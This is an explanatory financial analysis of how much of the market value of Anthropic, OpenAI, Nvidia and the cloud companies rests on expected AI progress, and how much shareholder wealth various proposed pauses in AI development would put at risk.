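# AI company valuations and the wealth a pause in AI development would put at risk

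## What does it mean for a share price to assume future progress?

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by the number of its shares. The market value of companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and of those that sell them chips and computing capacity, depends partly on profits that investors expect years from now. Some researchers, politicians and heads of AI companies want to slow or halt the development of more capable systems for safety reasons. If the expected profits depend on more capable systems, a halt would lower share prices, and shareholders would have a financial reason to resist it.

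The companies concerned are frontier laboratories, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which train the most capable general models; Nvidia, which sells the chips; and hyperscalers (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), which run very large cloud data centres. Training means making a model, and inference means running the finished model for its users. Optimism about AI was the main driver of share-price gains in the year to September 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Slow the AI race?* (2026), a news-agency report on what a slowdown might cost investors.

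### From future cash to today's price

A share gives its owner a claim on part of the cash that a company will generate. Investors value a payment due in a year at less than the same payment today, because they could invest the money in the meantime and because the payment might never come. The discount rate is the yearly return they require for the wait and the risk. At 10%, $110 a year from now is worth $100 today, and so is $121 two years from now.

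If the payments start next year and grow at a constant rate for ever, their discounted values add up to a short formula, the perpetuity formula:

value = next year's cash / (discount rate − growth rate)

If a company's payouts grow at a constant rate, its value is next year's payout divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. This formula works only while the growth rate is below the discount rate. Suppose a company will pay out $10bn next year and the discount rate is 10%. Without growth, it is worth $10bn / 0.10, or $100bn. If investors expect payouts to grow 3% a year, it is worth $10bn / 0.07, or about $143bn. The extra $43bn comes from expected growth, and it disappears when investors stop expecting growth, even if the company keeps every customer and all its machines keep running.

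| Expected growth | Value of the company | Part of the value that depends on growth | Part that comes from payments after year 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $100bn | 0% | 39% |
| 3% | $143bn | 30% | 52% |
| 5% | $200bn | 50% | 63% |
| 7% | $333bn | 70% | 76% |

A modest cut in expected growth, from 7% to 5%, lowers the price by 40%. The discount rate matters too. A Morgan Stanley paper on growth and share prices notes that assets whose cash flows lie far in the future are very sensitive to it. Raising the rate from 10% to 11% takes 9% off the price of the company without growth and 25% off the price of the one growing at 7%. The threat of a pause can therefore lower a price by reducing the growth investors expect or by making them demand a higher return for the uncertainty.

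The loss depends heavily on how long growth stops. If the company in the 3% row stays at $10bn for five extra years and then grows at 3% again, its value falls by 11% to about $127bn, compared with a 30% loss if growth never returns.

Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, applied the same logic to listed companies in *how much are you paying for growth* (2012). He divides a company into "assets in place" (investments it has already made) and "growth assets" (value that future growth should add). To value the assets in place, he divides the latest after-tax operating income by the cost of capital, which is the discount rate. He then subtracts the result from enterprise value, which is the market value of the shares plus debt minus cash. The remainder is what buyers pay for growth. For Google in 2012, the assets in place came to $92.8bn and the enterprise value to $152.8bn,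 so growth made up about 40% of the price. Growth made up none of the price for Microsoft and almost 99% for LinkedIn.

A share can be fairly priced even when this figure is high. Damodaran's sequel, *how much is growth worth* (2012), compared the price of growth with his own estimate of its value, and for Google the two almost matched. If the market has priced an AI company's growth correctly, a pause destroys value that investors would otherwise have received, but if the price is too high, investors would have lost some of that money even without a pause.

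The test works poorly for frontier laboratories. A company that loses money has no operating income to divide, so the test attributes its whole price to growth. Such a company can still be worth a lot because, as Damodaran tells his students, later cash can more than make up for early losses. A model may also earn money for only a few years before a better one replaces it. For assets that become obsolete, Damodaran counts income for a limited period. Ten billion dollars a year for five years is worth about $38bn at 10%, compared with $100bn if the income continued forever. A pause that bound every laboratory would extend the earning period of existing models, because they would keep their customers for longer.

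### Equipment, contracts and expectations

A pause could devalue equipment that companies have already bought, payments that customers have already promised, and growth that investors only expect.

The equipment is mainly chips and data centres, which companies pay for with capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets). It still works when training stops, and it loses value only to the extent that its other uses pay less. Many of the chips can be used for inference instead, but their location can make this harder. Up to 70% of new American data-centre capacity is in remote areas, where land and power are cheap, according to 張's *AI放緩誰先遭殃？*, a Taiwanese article on who would suffer first from a slowdown. The slow connection to users in these areas hardly affects training, but live voice conversation needs a fast one. Analysts at the broker Bernstein singled out CoreWeave, which rents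 out AI computing capacity and has 74% of its future power bookings in such areas.

CoreWeave's customers have also promised future payments, through take-or-pay contracts that they must honour whether or not they use the capacity. In the short run, these contracts protect CoreWeave and leave the loss with the customer. But they only work if the customer can pay, and a laboratory that loses money pays its suppliers partly with investors' money. Anthropic had quarterly losses and large commitments to finance its expansion when it prepared to sell shares to the public, according to El Cronista's *Wall Street* (2026). If investors lost faith in a laboratory's growth, it could become unable to pay its suppliers what it had promised.

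No machine or contract backs expected growth. It is the only part of the total that is purely paper wealth, meaning wealth that consists of the current price of an asset its owner has not sold. Hedge Fund Alpha, an investors' site, reproduces a calculation in which the value of Yahoo's growth more than five years ahead rose from near zero to over $200 a share and then fell to about $10 between 1997 and 2001. That component accounted for nearly all of the rise and fall in Yahoo's share price.

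Paper wealth can buy real things while the share price holds. Anthropic raised $81bn when it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Investors paid for a share of future profits, and the company can spend that cash on computing capacity now. If investors valued expected growth less, the next round of equipment would be harder to finance.

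### What would stop, and who would stop it

"Pause" covers several policies that would hurt different companies.

A training pause halts or caps the training of more capable models while existing models stay in use. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that users could keep using ChatGPT or Claude as they do today. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes what an international pause would require: a ban on training runs above a set amount of computation, monitoring of chips, limits on research that would make the ban easier to evade, and checks by other states. Inference would be controlled only if someone had already built a catastrophically dangerous system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also focuses on training and warns that controls on inference would be more invasive. Chip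 sales could continue during such a pause. In the model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), computing capacity keeps growing while both sides comply.

Some proposals for a pause would place more restrictions on existing products. A bill before the US Congress to ban artificial superintelligence would prohibit modifying or fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) any system trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department had issued safety rules. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), a column hostile to the bill, describes these provisions. A company could keep selling its current model but could not adapt it for a new customer.

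A limit on deployment restricts the release of a model that a company has already paid to train, so it directly reduces revenue. Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog critical of the company.

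A moratorium on building data centres cuts suppliers' orders but does not at first affect training or sales. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, would bar the construction or upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed a list of protections. Heffernan gives the main threshold as 20 megawatts of capacity, combined with dense server racks or liquid cooling. *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), from the partisan outlet American Journal News, reports that hundreds of American municipalities have already passed their own bans. The effect on models would come late. Praveen Agrawal, an executive at the lender OakNorth, told NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) that capacity under construction should keep model upgrades on track through 2028.

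Other proposals would slow development without stopping it. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) sorts them into limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards that a developer must meet before going further, and caps on how much progress may happen in a given time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slower progress but says this does not mean halting training.

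The effect of a pause on a company's value depends as much on who pauses as on what they pause. Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed the main training stage of its next model by at least six weeks while continuing smaller internal research, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). At a 10% discount rate, cash that arrives six weeks late loses only about 1% of its value. The more serious risk for a company that pauses alone is losing customers, investors and researchers to competitors in the meantime. OpenAI, which paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, spoke of a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Much of such a loss is a transfer from one laboratory's shareholders to another's.

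An industry agreement prevents that transfer among its members. Amodei proposes one among companies in democratic countries, but concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Companies outside the agreement could still catch up. An international agreement would cover those companies too, so one country's investors would not gain what another's lose. It would probably be temporary. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), most proposals are for agreements that would eventually end, because broad limits mean giving up the benefits of AI.

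### The argument in four premises

The case that wealth stands in the way of a pause runs as follows.

1. The share prices of AI companies and their suppliers assume continued growth.
2. That growth depends on more capable models.
3. A pause would therefore destroy a great deal of wealth.
4. The owners of that wealth can prevent the pause, and will.

It resembles the carbon bubble, the claim that fossil-fuel companies are overvalued because climate limits would leave part of their reserves unburned.

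Damodaran's method can support the first premise but not the second, because it measures how much growth is built into a price without identifying the source of that growth. A laboratory grows when its next model can do work that the last one could not. It also grows when more firms adopt its existing model or current customers use it more. A training pause directly threatens only the growth that better models bring. In the example above, if two thirds of the $43bn came from wider use, a permanent training pause would cost about $14bn of the $143bn, or 10%. A building moratorium could cost more, since wider use needs capacity for inference. 80,000 Hours thinks that people have "barely scratched the surface" of current models, but gives no figures. However, a training pause could also reduce revenue from wider use, because some customers may be adopting today's models in the expectation of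 better ones soon, and competition may push down the price of a model that stops improving.

Better models might still bring some growth even under a strict cap on computation. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* predicts that improved data and algorithms would keep raising capabilities under such a cap, which is why the regime in *The Closing Window* also restricts research.

The third premise needs a starting price, and today's price already reflects how likely investors think a pause is. If they see a 10% chance that the 3% company will never grow, they will pay about $139bn for it. If they come to see a 20% chance, the price drops to about $134bn before any pause begins, and the pause itself can no longer destroy the wealth already lost. In November 2026, companies in the S&P 500 lost nearly $3 trillion of market value in a day. Analysts attributed the fall to fear that a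 Democratic Congress would regulate AI, though El Cronista noted that no such law existed.

As for the fourth premise, not all the owners stand to lose. When the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September, Nvidia's shares fell by more than 3% while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, attributed the split to capital expenditure, which Nvidia needs to continue and the others could profit by cutting. Some opponents of a pause also give reasons other than money. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He also runs a company whose value depends on continuing, so his stated reasons can't show how much money influences his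 position. The superintelligence bill had received no hearing by November 2026, which fits the fourth premise, but this may also be because all its sponsors in the House were Democrats, whose party would not control Congress until January.

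## How much further progress do the prices of AI laboratories assume?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-documented case because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (the US market regulator) on 26 October 2026, leaving the share price blank. Amendments on 2 and 10 November added third-quarter results, a price range and a total for the company's computing contracts. Readers can use these documents to estimate how much growth investors are paying for and, less precisely, how much of that growth depends on better models.

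### From $965bn to $2.2tn in seven months

Private investors valued Anthropic at $965bn in May 2026, and by mid-August shareholders were talking of $2tn. In October that figure fell to about $1.5tn within a week, after the company had shown investors some of its finances, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Investors were disappointed that growth had slowed. Revenue had risen 145% from the first quarter to the second but only about 45% from the second to the third, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. AI shares were falling generally at the time, so slower growth may not explain the whole drop.

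On 10 November Anthropic set a range of $70 to $78 a share. Press reports of the company's value differed by almost $400bn because they counted different shares. At $78, the 13.1bn shares that would exist after the sale were worth $1.02tn. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range* gave a fully diluted value, which adds employees' options and restricted shares, of $1.405tn. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) added up the options and restricted shares in the prospectus summary and reached only $1.24tn, so the press figure must include about 2bn shares that are not in the summary. Fully diluted value is the better figure to compare with revenue, since option holders will share in the profits. It is slightly too high, because they must pay to exercise their options.

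Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on 18 November, valuing the company at about $1.5tn fully diluted, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Minden korábbi rekordot megdöntött az Anthropic tőzsdei bevezetése* (2026). That implies about 18.1bn shares, which is the count used in the fully diluted column below from the offer price onwards. The first day's prices come from WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) and the later ones from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

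| Date (2026) | Share price | Value of existing shares | Fully diluted value | Fully diluted value / annualised third-quarter revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 November, top of range | $78 | $1.02tn | $1.41tn | 21 |
| 18 November, offer price | $83 | $1.10tn | $1.50tn | 22 |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $1.48tn | $2.02tn | 30 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.29tn | $1.76tn | 26 |
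| 25 November, low | $73.85 | $0.98tn | $1.33tn | 20 |
| 3 December, record | $122.18 | $1.63tn | $2.21tn | 33 |

The last column uses third-quarter revenue of $16.96bn, which is $67.8bn annualised. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) took the quarterly figure from the first amendment. The choice of period matters because Anthropic was growing so fast. By the end of October its annualised revenue had reached $81bn, and the offer price was about 19 times that amount.

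The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* used projected second-quarter revenue to calculate the multiple in May, which was also about 22. The company's value and revenue both rose by about 55% between May and the offer, so investors paid about the same for each dollar of revenue. But after the offer, between 25 November and 3 December, the fully diluted value rose by almost $900bn, although Anthropic published no new accounts.

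### What sales would justify the price?

A buyer at the offer price who wants a return of 10% a year needs the company to be worth $1.5tn × 1.1^5, or about $2.42tn, at the end of 2031. This assumes that Anthropic pays no dividends before then and issues no more shares. If its payouts then grow at 5% a year for ever, the perpetuity formula gives the payout it needs in 2032:

$2.42tn × (0.10 − 0.05) = $121bn

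Anthropic could pay that out of revenue of $483bn if a quarter of it remained for shareholders after all costs, taxes and spending on equipment. This is about seven times its annualised third-quarter revenue, and reaching it would take six years of growth at 39% a year. The next table shows how the revenue needed in 2032 changes with the assumptions.

| Share of revenue left for shareholders | Offer price, 5% growth after 2032 | Offer price, 3% growth after 2032 | Price on 3 December, 5% growth after 2032 |
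| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | $805bn | $1,127bn | $1,186bn |
| 25% | $483bn | $676bn | $712bn |
| 35% | $345bn | $483bn | $508bn |

For comparison, OpenAI projected in 2025 that its 2030 revenue would be $200bn, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*. The industry has since grown faster than it planned.

The same method gives a rough split between the existing business and growth. If Anthropic's sales stayed at their third-quarter level for ever and 25% of them went to shareholders, shareholders would receive $17bn a year, which is worth $170bn at a 10% discount rate. Anthropic also held about $132bn in cash and similar investments at the end of June, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). The flotation and a private sale of shares brought in about $105bn more. Together the cash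 and the existing sales are worth a little over $400bn, which is 27% of the offer value and 18% of the value on 3 December, and growth accounts for the rest.

The 25% margin is a guess about what a mature laboratory could earn. At a 50% margin, cash and existing sales would support 38% of the offer value. But under Damodaran's test, all of the offer value except the cash would count as growth, because Anthropic made an operating loss of $567m in the third quarter.

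### Would the growth stop without new models?

Lorica (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO* that more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released in the six months before September. This figure measures how quickly customers switch to new models, not how much revenue Anthropic would lose without them. If a software company moved from one Claude model to the next in June, its spending on the new model counts towards the 80% even if it would have kept paying for the old one.

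During a pause, such a customer's choice would depend on whether a competitor had something better. The third quarter offers a weak test of this, because Claude had arguably fallen behind. In a close reading of the prospectus, the newsletter thezvi attributes the slower growth partly to three Claude models that users disliked and a strong release from OpenAI. It also mentions problems with data retention and a possible summer lull. Revenue still rose by 47% that quarter. Quality relative to competitors seems to matter a lot for growth, but Anthropic could evidently sell more without having the best model.

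Open models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long it could do so. Yeni Şafak reports an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that they trail closed models by only about four months on average. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Morningstar, an investment research firm, found that the price of processing a given amount of text had dropped from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents, halving about every four and a half months. Anthropic could expect to face an equally good and much cheaper competitor within a few months if it stopped training while Moonshot continued. A pause that also bound Moonshot would largely prevent this.

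Anthropic has room to cut prices. It spent $2.4bn on computing for customers in the first half of 2026, compared with revenue of $16.3bn, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It could have charged 85% less and still covered that cost, but would have had nothing left for salaries, research or the cloud companies that resell Claude. Many customers also pay more for Claude when cheaper models are available. On the developer platform Vercel, open models handled more than half of the text in August, but Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the spending.

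Anthropic told investors that its lead is central to its business, listing its ability to "remain and define the frontier" among the things that set it apart, according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups from “time to time* (2026). According to Yeni Şafak, it also warned that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious competitors. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that the company had already delayed training one powerful model over security concerns. A prospectus lists almost every conceivable risk to protect the company from lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence of how much a delay would cost.

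The business plan is better evidence, because Anthropic used it to attract investors. thezvi reads the core of it as "closing the loop", or having Claude do the research that produces the next Claude, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors if it fails. Rijo reports that in the November amendment the company added that it might "imminently" reach a level its safety policy defines as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". An investor who believes this plan expects models to improve faster than they do now. A cap on large training runs would slow the plan, and the stricter proposals that also restrict research could end it.

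### What a training pause would save

Anthropic spends much of its money on models it does not yet sell. It spent $8.95bn on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27% of this went on serving paying customers and at least 66%, or $5.9bn, went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts research computing alone at $9.7bn, but this is more than the $8.95bn total, so it probably includes other research costs.

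If Anthropic had avoided the entire $5.9bn, it would have made an operating profit of about $5.2bn in those six months instead of a loss of $693m. But it could avoid only the costs it had not already committed to. The easiest to cut is the capacity it rents at short notice, which cost $5bn in the third quarter and was much more expensive than capacity under long contracts. Without that cost, Anthropic would have made a profit of $4.4bn in the third quarter instead of a loss.

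Anthropic could also use its training chips to serve customers. It told investors that demand regularly exceeds its available computing capacity. In the first half of the year, each dollar of computing for customers brought in almost $7 of revenue. If Anthropic had sold a fifth of its research computing to customers at that rate, it would have brought in about $8bn more in revenue. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the unmet demand may come from people who would not pay today's prices.

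These gains limit shareholders' losses but could not replace the growth they have paid for. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had 66% of its revenue left after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. At third-quarter sales, this would be $45bn a year. Even on the very generous assumptions that Anthropic had no other costs, paid no tax and never had to lower its prices, a permanent income of that size would be worth about $450bn at a 10% discount rate, or 30% of the offer value.

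### What Anthropic would still owe

The company put its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4bn in the first amendment and $900.9bn in the second. Almost all of this is for computing and infrastructure. Of the second total, $70.7bn falls due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest extends to 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The accounts for the end of June give a narrower figure of $265.6bn, which covers minimum purchases and excludes equipment leases and everything signed since.

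Lower totals in the press mostly date from October, when Anthropic had left its own total blank and journalists added up individual contracts. Yeni Şafak counts at least $417bn in commitments since late 2025 that Anthropic must pay whatever happens to its business. Kahn counts at least $475bn in cloud purchases, and up to $750bn with chip leases. The highest figure, $807bn, is a New York Times tally reported by Muppidi and Hirsch that includes contracts Anthropic can cancel. Anthropic would not necessarily have to pay any of these totals during a pause.

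The cancellation terms therefore matter more than the total. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals with stated amounts will average about $103bn a year once the suppliers have delivered the capacity. The yearly figures below spread each contract evenly over its term, except that the figure for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, uses the full monthly rate.

| Supplier | Stated amount | Average per year | Can Anthropic leave? |
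| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5bn | $37bn | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Broadcom | $161.2bn | $32bn | Only if Broadcom defaults |
| Google | at least $114.5bn | $16bn | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least $110bn | $11bn | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | $7bn | Only after a breach or for capacity not delivered |

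If a pause began in 2027 and froze revenue at the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would have about $55bn a year after partner fees and marketing, $48bn less than the five contracts cost. Cancelling the SpaceXAI deal would shrink the gap to about $11bn, not counting salaries and smaller contracts. With more than $230bn in cash, Anthropic could survive this for years, but it would be spending money that shareholders now count as theirs on capacity it had ordered for a much larger business.

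These contracts are another sign of the growth Anthropic expects. In the second quarter it took in $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. To keep that ratio while spending $103bn a year on computing, it would need annual revenue of about $214bn, three times the current rate. But most of its customers pay by use and can leave at short notice, and at the end of June customers had committed to only about $10.8bn of future business, according to Kahn.

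### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI, which Anthropic overtook in valuation in May, is harder to assess because its prospectus is still confidential. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a listing this year "ill-advised", and the company plans to wait until 2027, after seeing how investors treat Anthropic. Under its 2025 projections, OpenAI would need revenue of at least $100bn in 2028 to meet investors' expectations, would still lose $47bn that year, and would only break even around 2030. On those projections, its value comes from expected growth even more clearly than Anthropic's does, but they are old enough that its current finances may be quite different.

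SpaceX listed in June at a value of $1.77tn, according to tv3.lt's *„Claude“ kūrėja žengia į biržą*, and was worth just under $2tn in November. It owns rockets as well as an AI business, so its price doesn't measure what investors pay for AI alone. SpaceX is also exposed to a training pause as a supplier, because Anthropic could cancel a contract worth about $3.1bn a month. Part of Anthropic's savings would therefore come out of SpaceX's revenue.

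### The case that sales already justify the price

Optimistic investors can point out that Anthropic has repeatedly beaten forecasts that looked too high. In 2025 it hoped for revenue of up to $15.2bn in 2026 and $70bn in 2028, according to The Decoder. Its revenue was $33.2bn in the first nine months of 2026, and its annualised third-quarter sales almost matched the target for 2028. If revenue kept growing at the third quarter's slower pace, it would reach $483bn in about fifteen months, compared with the six years that the offer price allows.

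The growth has also cost less than the headlines suggest. Anthropic reported a loss of $80.7bn for the first half of the year, but $72.4bn of this was an accounting charge caused by the rise in its own valuation. By the end of June it had raised $141bn from investors and still held about $131bn, as thezvi notes. Lorica found that revenue per dollar spent on computing, including training new models, had risen from 40 cents to $2.08 in little more than a year.

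This record makes the price look less reckless, but Anthropic kept releasing better models throughout, so it doesn't show how fast sales would have grown without them. Early customers may also be unusual. Lorica argues that cheaper software leads companies to write more of it, whereas an insurer that processes claims faster doesn't get more claims to process. If he is right, sales of existing models could level off sooner outside programming. Revenue is also concentrated, with five customers accounting for a quarter of it.

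Still, a pause would cost shareholders less if the optimists are right about existing products. Suppose wider use of today's models alone tripled Anthropic's revenue to $200bn by 2032, and 35% of that revenue went to shareholders because the company no longer paid for training. If these payments then grew by 3% to 5% a year, they would justify 41% to 58% of the offer value, but only 28% to 39% of the value on 3 December. Investors who bought at that record price are therefore relying much more on future models than those who bought at the offer.

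## How much do the prices of Nvidia and the cloud companies assume?

Much of what Anthropic and OpenAI spend on computing becomes revenue for cloud companies, which buy most of their chips from Nvidia. A pause would affect these suppliers differently, because a cloud company earns rent on all the chips it owns, including old ones, while Nvidia earns most of its money from selling new ones.

### Why a chip supplier depends on growth

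Suppose Nvidia's customers own 100 units of computing equipment, each unit lasts five years, and the fleet has been growing 50% a year for some time. The customers must have bought about 38 of them in the past year, 26 the year before, and 17, 11 and 8 in the three years before that. To grow by another 50%, they need 58 units next year: 50 to enlarge the fleet and 8 to replace the oldest. If they keep the fleet at 100 instead, they need only the 8 replacements.

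| What customers do next year | Units they buy | Change in the supplier's sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expand the fleet by 50% | 57.6 | +50% |
| Expand it by 31% | 38.4 | 0% |
| Expand it by 20% | 27.6 | −28% |
| Keep it at 100 units | 7.6 | −80% |

The supplier loses more than a quarter of its sales in a year when its customers expand by 20%. If they stop expanding, sales recover somewhat as the bigger recent batches wear out and need replacing, but they average only 20 units a year, 48% below last year's level. Sales stay at 38 units a year only if the fleet grows to 192 units over the next four years. A forecast of flat Nvidia sales therefore implies that its customers will nearly double their equipment.

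AI use could keep growing while Nvidia's sales fell, because replacement chips do more work than the old ones and a training pause would free chips for serving customers. If Anthropic had moved a third of the computing it used for training, research and its own work in the first half of 2026 to serving customers, its capacity to serve them would have been about 80% higher without any new chips. Some data centres, however, are too remote to be used this way.

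A short halt would do much less harm. If the customers in the example stopped expanding for one year and then returned to 50% growth, they would buy 8 units in the first year and 61 in the second. Nvidia's sales might not fall by the full amount, because customers are still waiting for chips. Colette Kress, its finance chief, said in November that demand exceeded supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

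### What investors pay for Nvidia's profits

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8bn for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6bn of this. Net profit was $65.3bn, or $2.70 a share. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130bn in the current quarter, 12% more, but that quarter is a week longer than usual, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4%. For the next fiscal year, which roughly matches 2027, the company has raised its forecast of revenue growth from 70% to 75%.

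Nvidia's market value was about $3.66tn on 2 December, according to the German investors' article *Nvidia-Aktie* (2026). Its shares closed that day at $151.72, as International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Slides as Jensen Huang Faces Senators Under Oath* reports. Nvidia's price-to-earnings ratio, which is the share price divided by a year's profit per share, was 14 if the third quarter's profit is annualised. International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Rockets 33% After Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* gives a lower ratio of 13.5 for the past twelve months, but it seems to use the share price from before the jump it reports. At $151.72, the same twelve months' profits give a ratio of about 16.

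Investors often look at expected profit instead. CryptoPotato's *Nvidia Is Firing on All Cylinders* (2026) put the share price at about 10.4 times the coming year's earnings, implying that analysts expect profit of about $15 a share, or $363bn in total. On 2 December the ratio was close to 10. Under the perpetuity formula with a 10% discount rate, a company that pays out all its profit and never grows is worth 10 times next year's profit. Nvidia's price therefore seems to assume one more year of rapid growth and none afterwards.

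This is less cautious than it looks, because the formula assumes that the $363bn arrives every year for ever. That is a strong assumption for an equipment supplier, since its customers would have to keep buying at next year's record pace. The table shows what Nvidia would be worth if its profit settled at other levels. In the two cases without expansion, data-centre sales fall by 48%, as in the example, while other sales and operating expenses stay at their third-quarter levels.

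| Yearly profit from now on | Value at a 10% discount rate | Share of market value on 2 December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next year's expected profit, $363bn | $3.63tn | 99% |
| Third-quarter profit, annualised, $261bn | $2.61tn | 71% |
| Customers stop expanding, $131bn | $1.31tn | 36% |
| Customers stop expanding and gross margin falls to 60%, $99bn | $0.99tn | 27% |

Under Damodaran's test, growth would account for only about 29% of Nvidia's price, far less than for Anthropic. But the test treats the third quarter's profit as if it came from assets in place, when much of it comes from customers who are expanding. The last row allows for lower prices for Nvidia's products. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, is now about 75% and would be hard to maintain if customers no longer competed for scarce chips.

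The same price also fits different expectations. Suppose profit grows 20% a year from $363bn to about $750bn in the fifth year, then drops by nearly two thirds and stays at that level. At a 10% discount rate, this is also worth $3.66tn. An investor who expects a long boom and then a crash would pay the same for Nvidia as one who expects a plateau, but a pause next year would cost the first investor much more of the profit they expected.

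Nvidia's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was almost $44bn in the third quarter, about two thirds of its net profit. If that proportion were permanent, Nvidia would have to grow by more than 3% a year for ever to justify its price.

### Published valuations

A reverse valuation starts from the share price and works out what the company must earn to justify it. Damodaran has judged Nvidia this way, though without giving a full set of figures. "You need too much to go right to break even," he said, according to Finviz's *Top Valuation Expert Says AI Market Needs Trillions in Revenue*. He had sold his own Nvidia shares in stages over four years. He seems to have made the remark when the shares cost more than they do now, so he might judge the current price less harshly.

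Morningstar's *This onetime AI market darling is now surprisingly undervalued* uses forecast profits to estimate Nvidia's fair value at $280 a share, or 20 times its earnings in fiscal 2028. That implies earnings of $14 a share, slightly less than the $15 that other analysts seem to expect for roughly the same period. Morningstar is therefore no more optimistic than they are about next year. It values the shares at almost twice the market price mainly because it expects "robust growth" after that, with operating margins staying between the high 50s and mid-60s for ten years. Across all of Nvidia's shares, the gap between $280 and the market price is about $3.1tn.

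Investors have grown more doubtful about those later years. Earlier in 2026 the shares cost about $210, or about 21 times expected earnings of $10 a share, according to an analysis carried by Cbonds, a financial data site. By its account, even sceptical investors accepted the forecast for the coming year but doubted "everything after that". Since then expected earnings have risen by half, and the share price has fallen by more than a quarter.

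Some of this doubt is not about AI. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive on 12 November over a scandal about his relationships, including one with a businesswoman allegedly linked to Chinese intelligence. *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (Hong, 2026) reports that the shares rose 31% on the day the board brought him back, adding almost $1tn to Nvidia's market value. Part of that gain may still reflect expected growth, because analysts had worried that Nvidia would struggle to secure enough supplies without Huang's personal relationships. The shares fell again on 2 December over exports to China, although Nvidia's forecast already assumes no sales of data-centre chips there.

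Investigations and possible penalties lower Nvidia's price, so the formula understates investors' expectations of AI. If they have cut Nvidia's value by a fifth, the price implies growth of about 2% a year after 2027 rather than none. Investors could then lose more in a pause than the ratio of 10 suggests.

### What Nvidia has promised to buy and guarantee

By the end of October, Nvidia had committed to buying $390bn of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $119bn six months earlier. Of this, $203bn falls due in fiscal 2028. If revenue grows 75% to about $750bn and the gross margin is 72% to 73%, as the company forecasts, making its products will cost a little over $200bn. Nvidia has therefore ordered roughly what it needs to meet its forecast.

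If sales stayed at the third-quarter rate instead, those costs would be about $127bn, and Nvidia could be left with about $75bn of parts and capacity it didn't need that year. It could store some of the parts or renegotiate, and its profits are large enough to absorb the loss. But a sudden pause would cost Nvidia more than lost sales alone.

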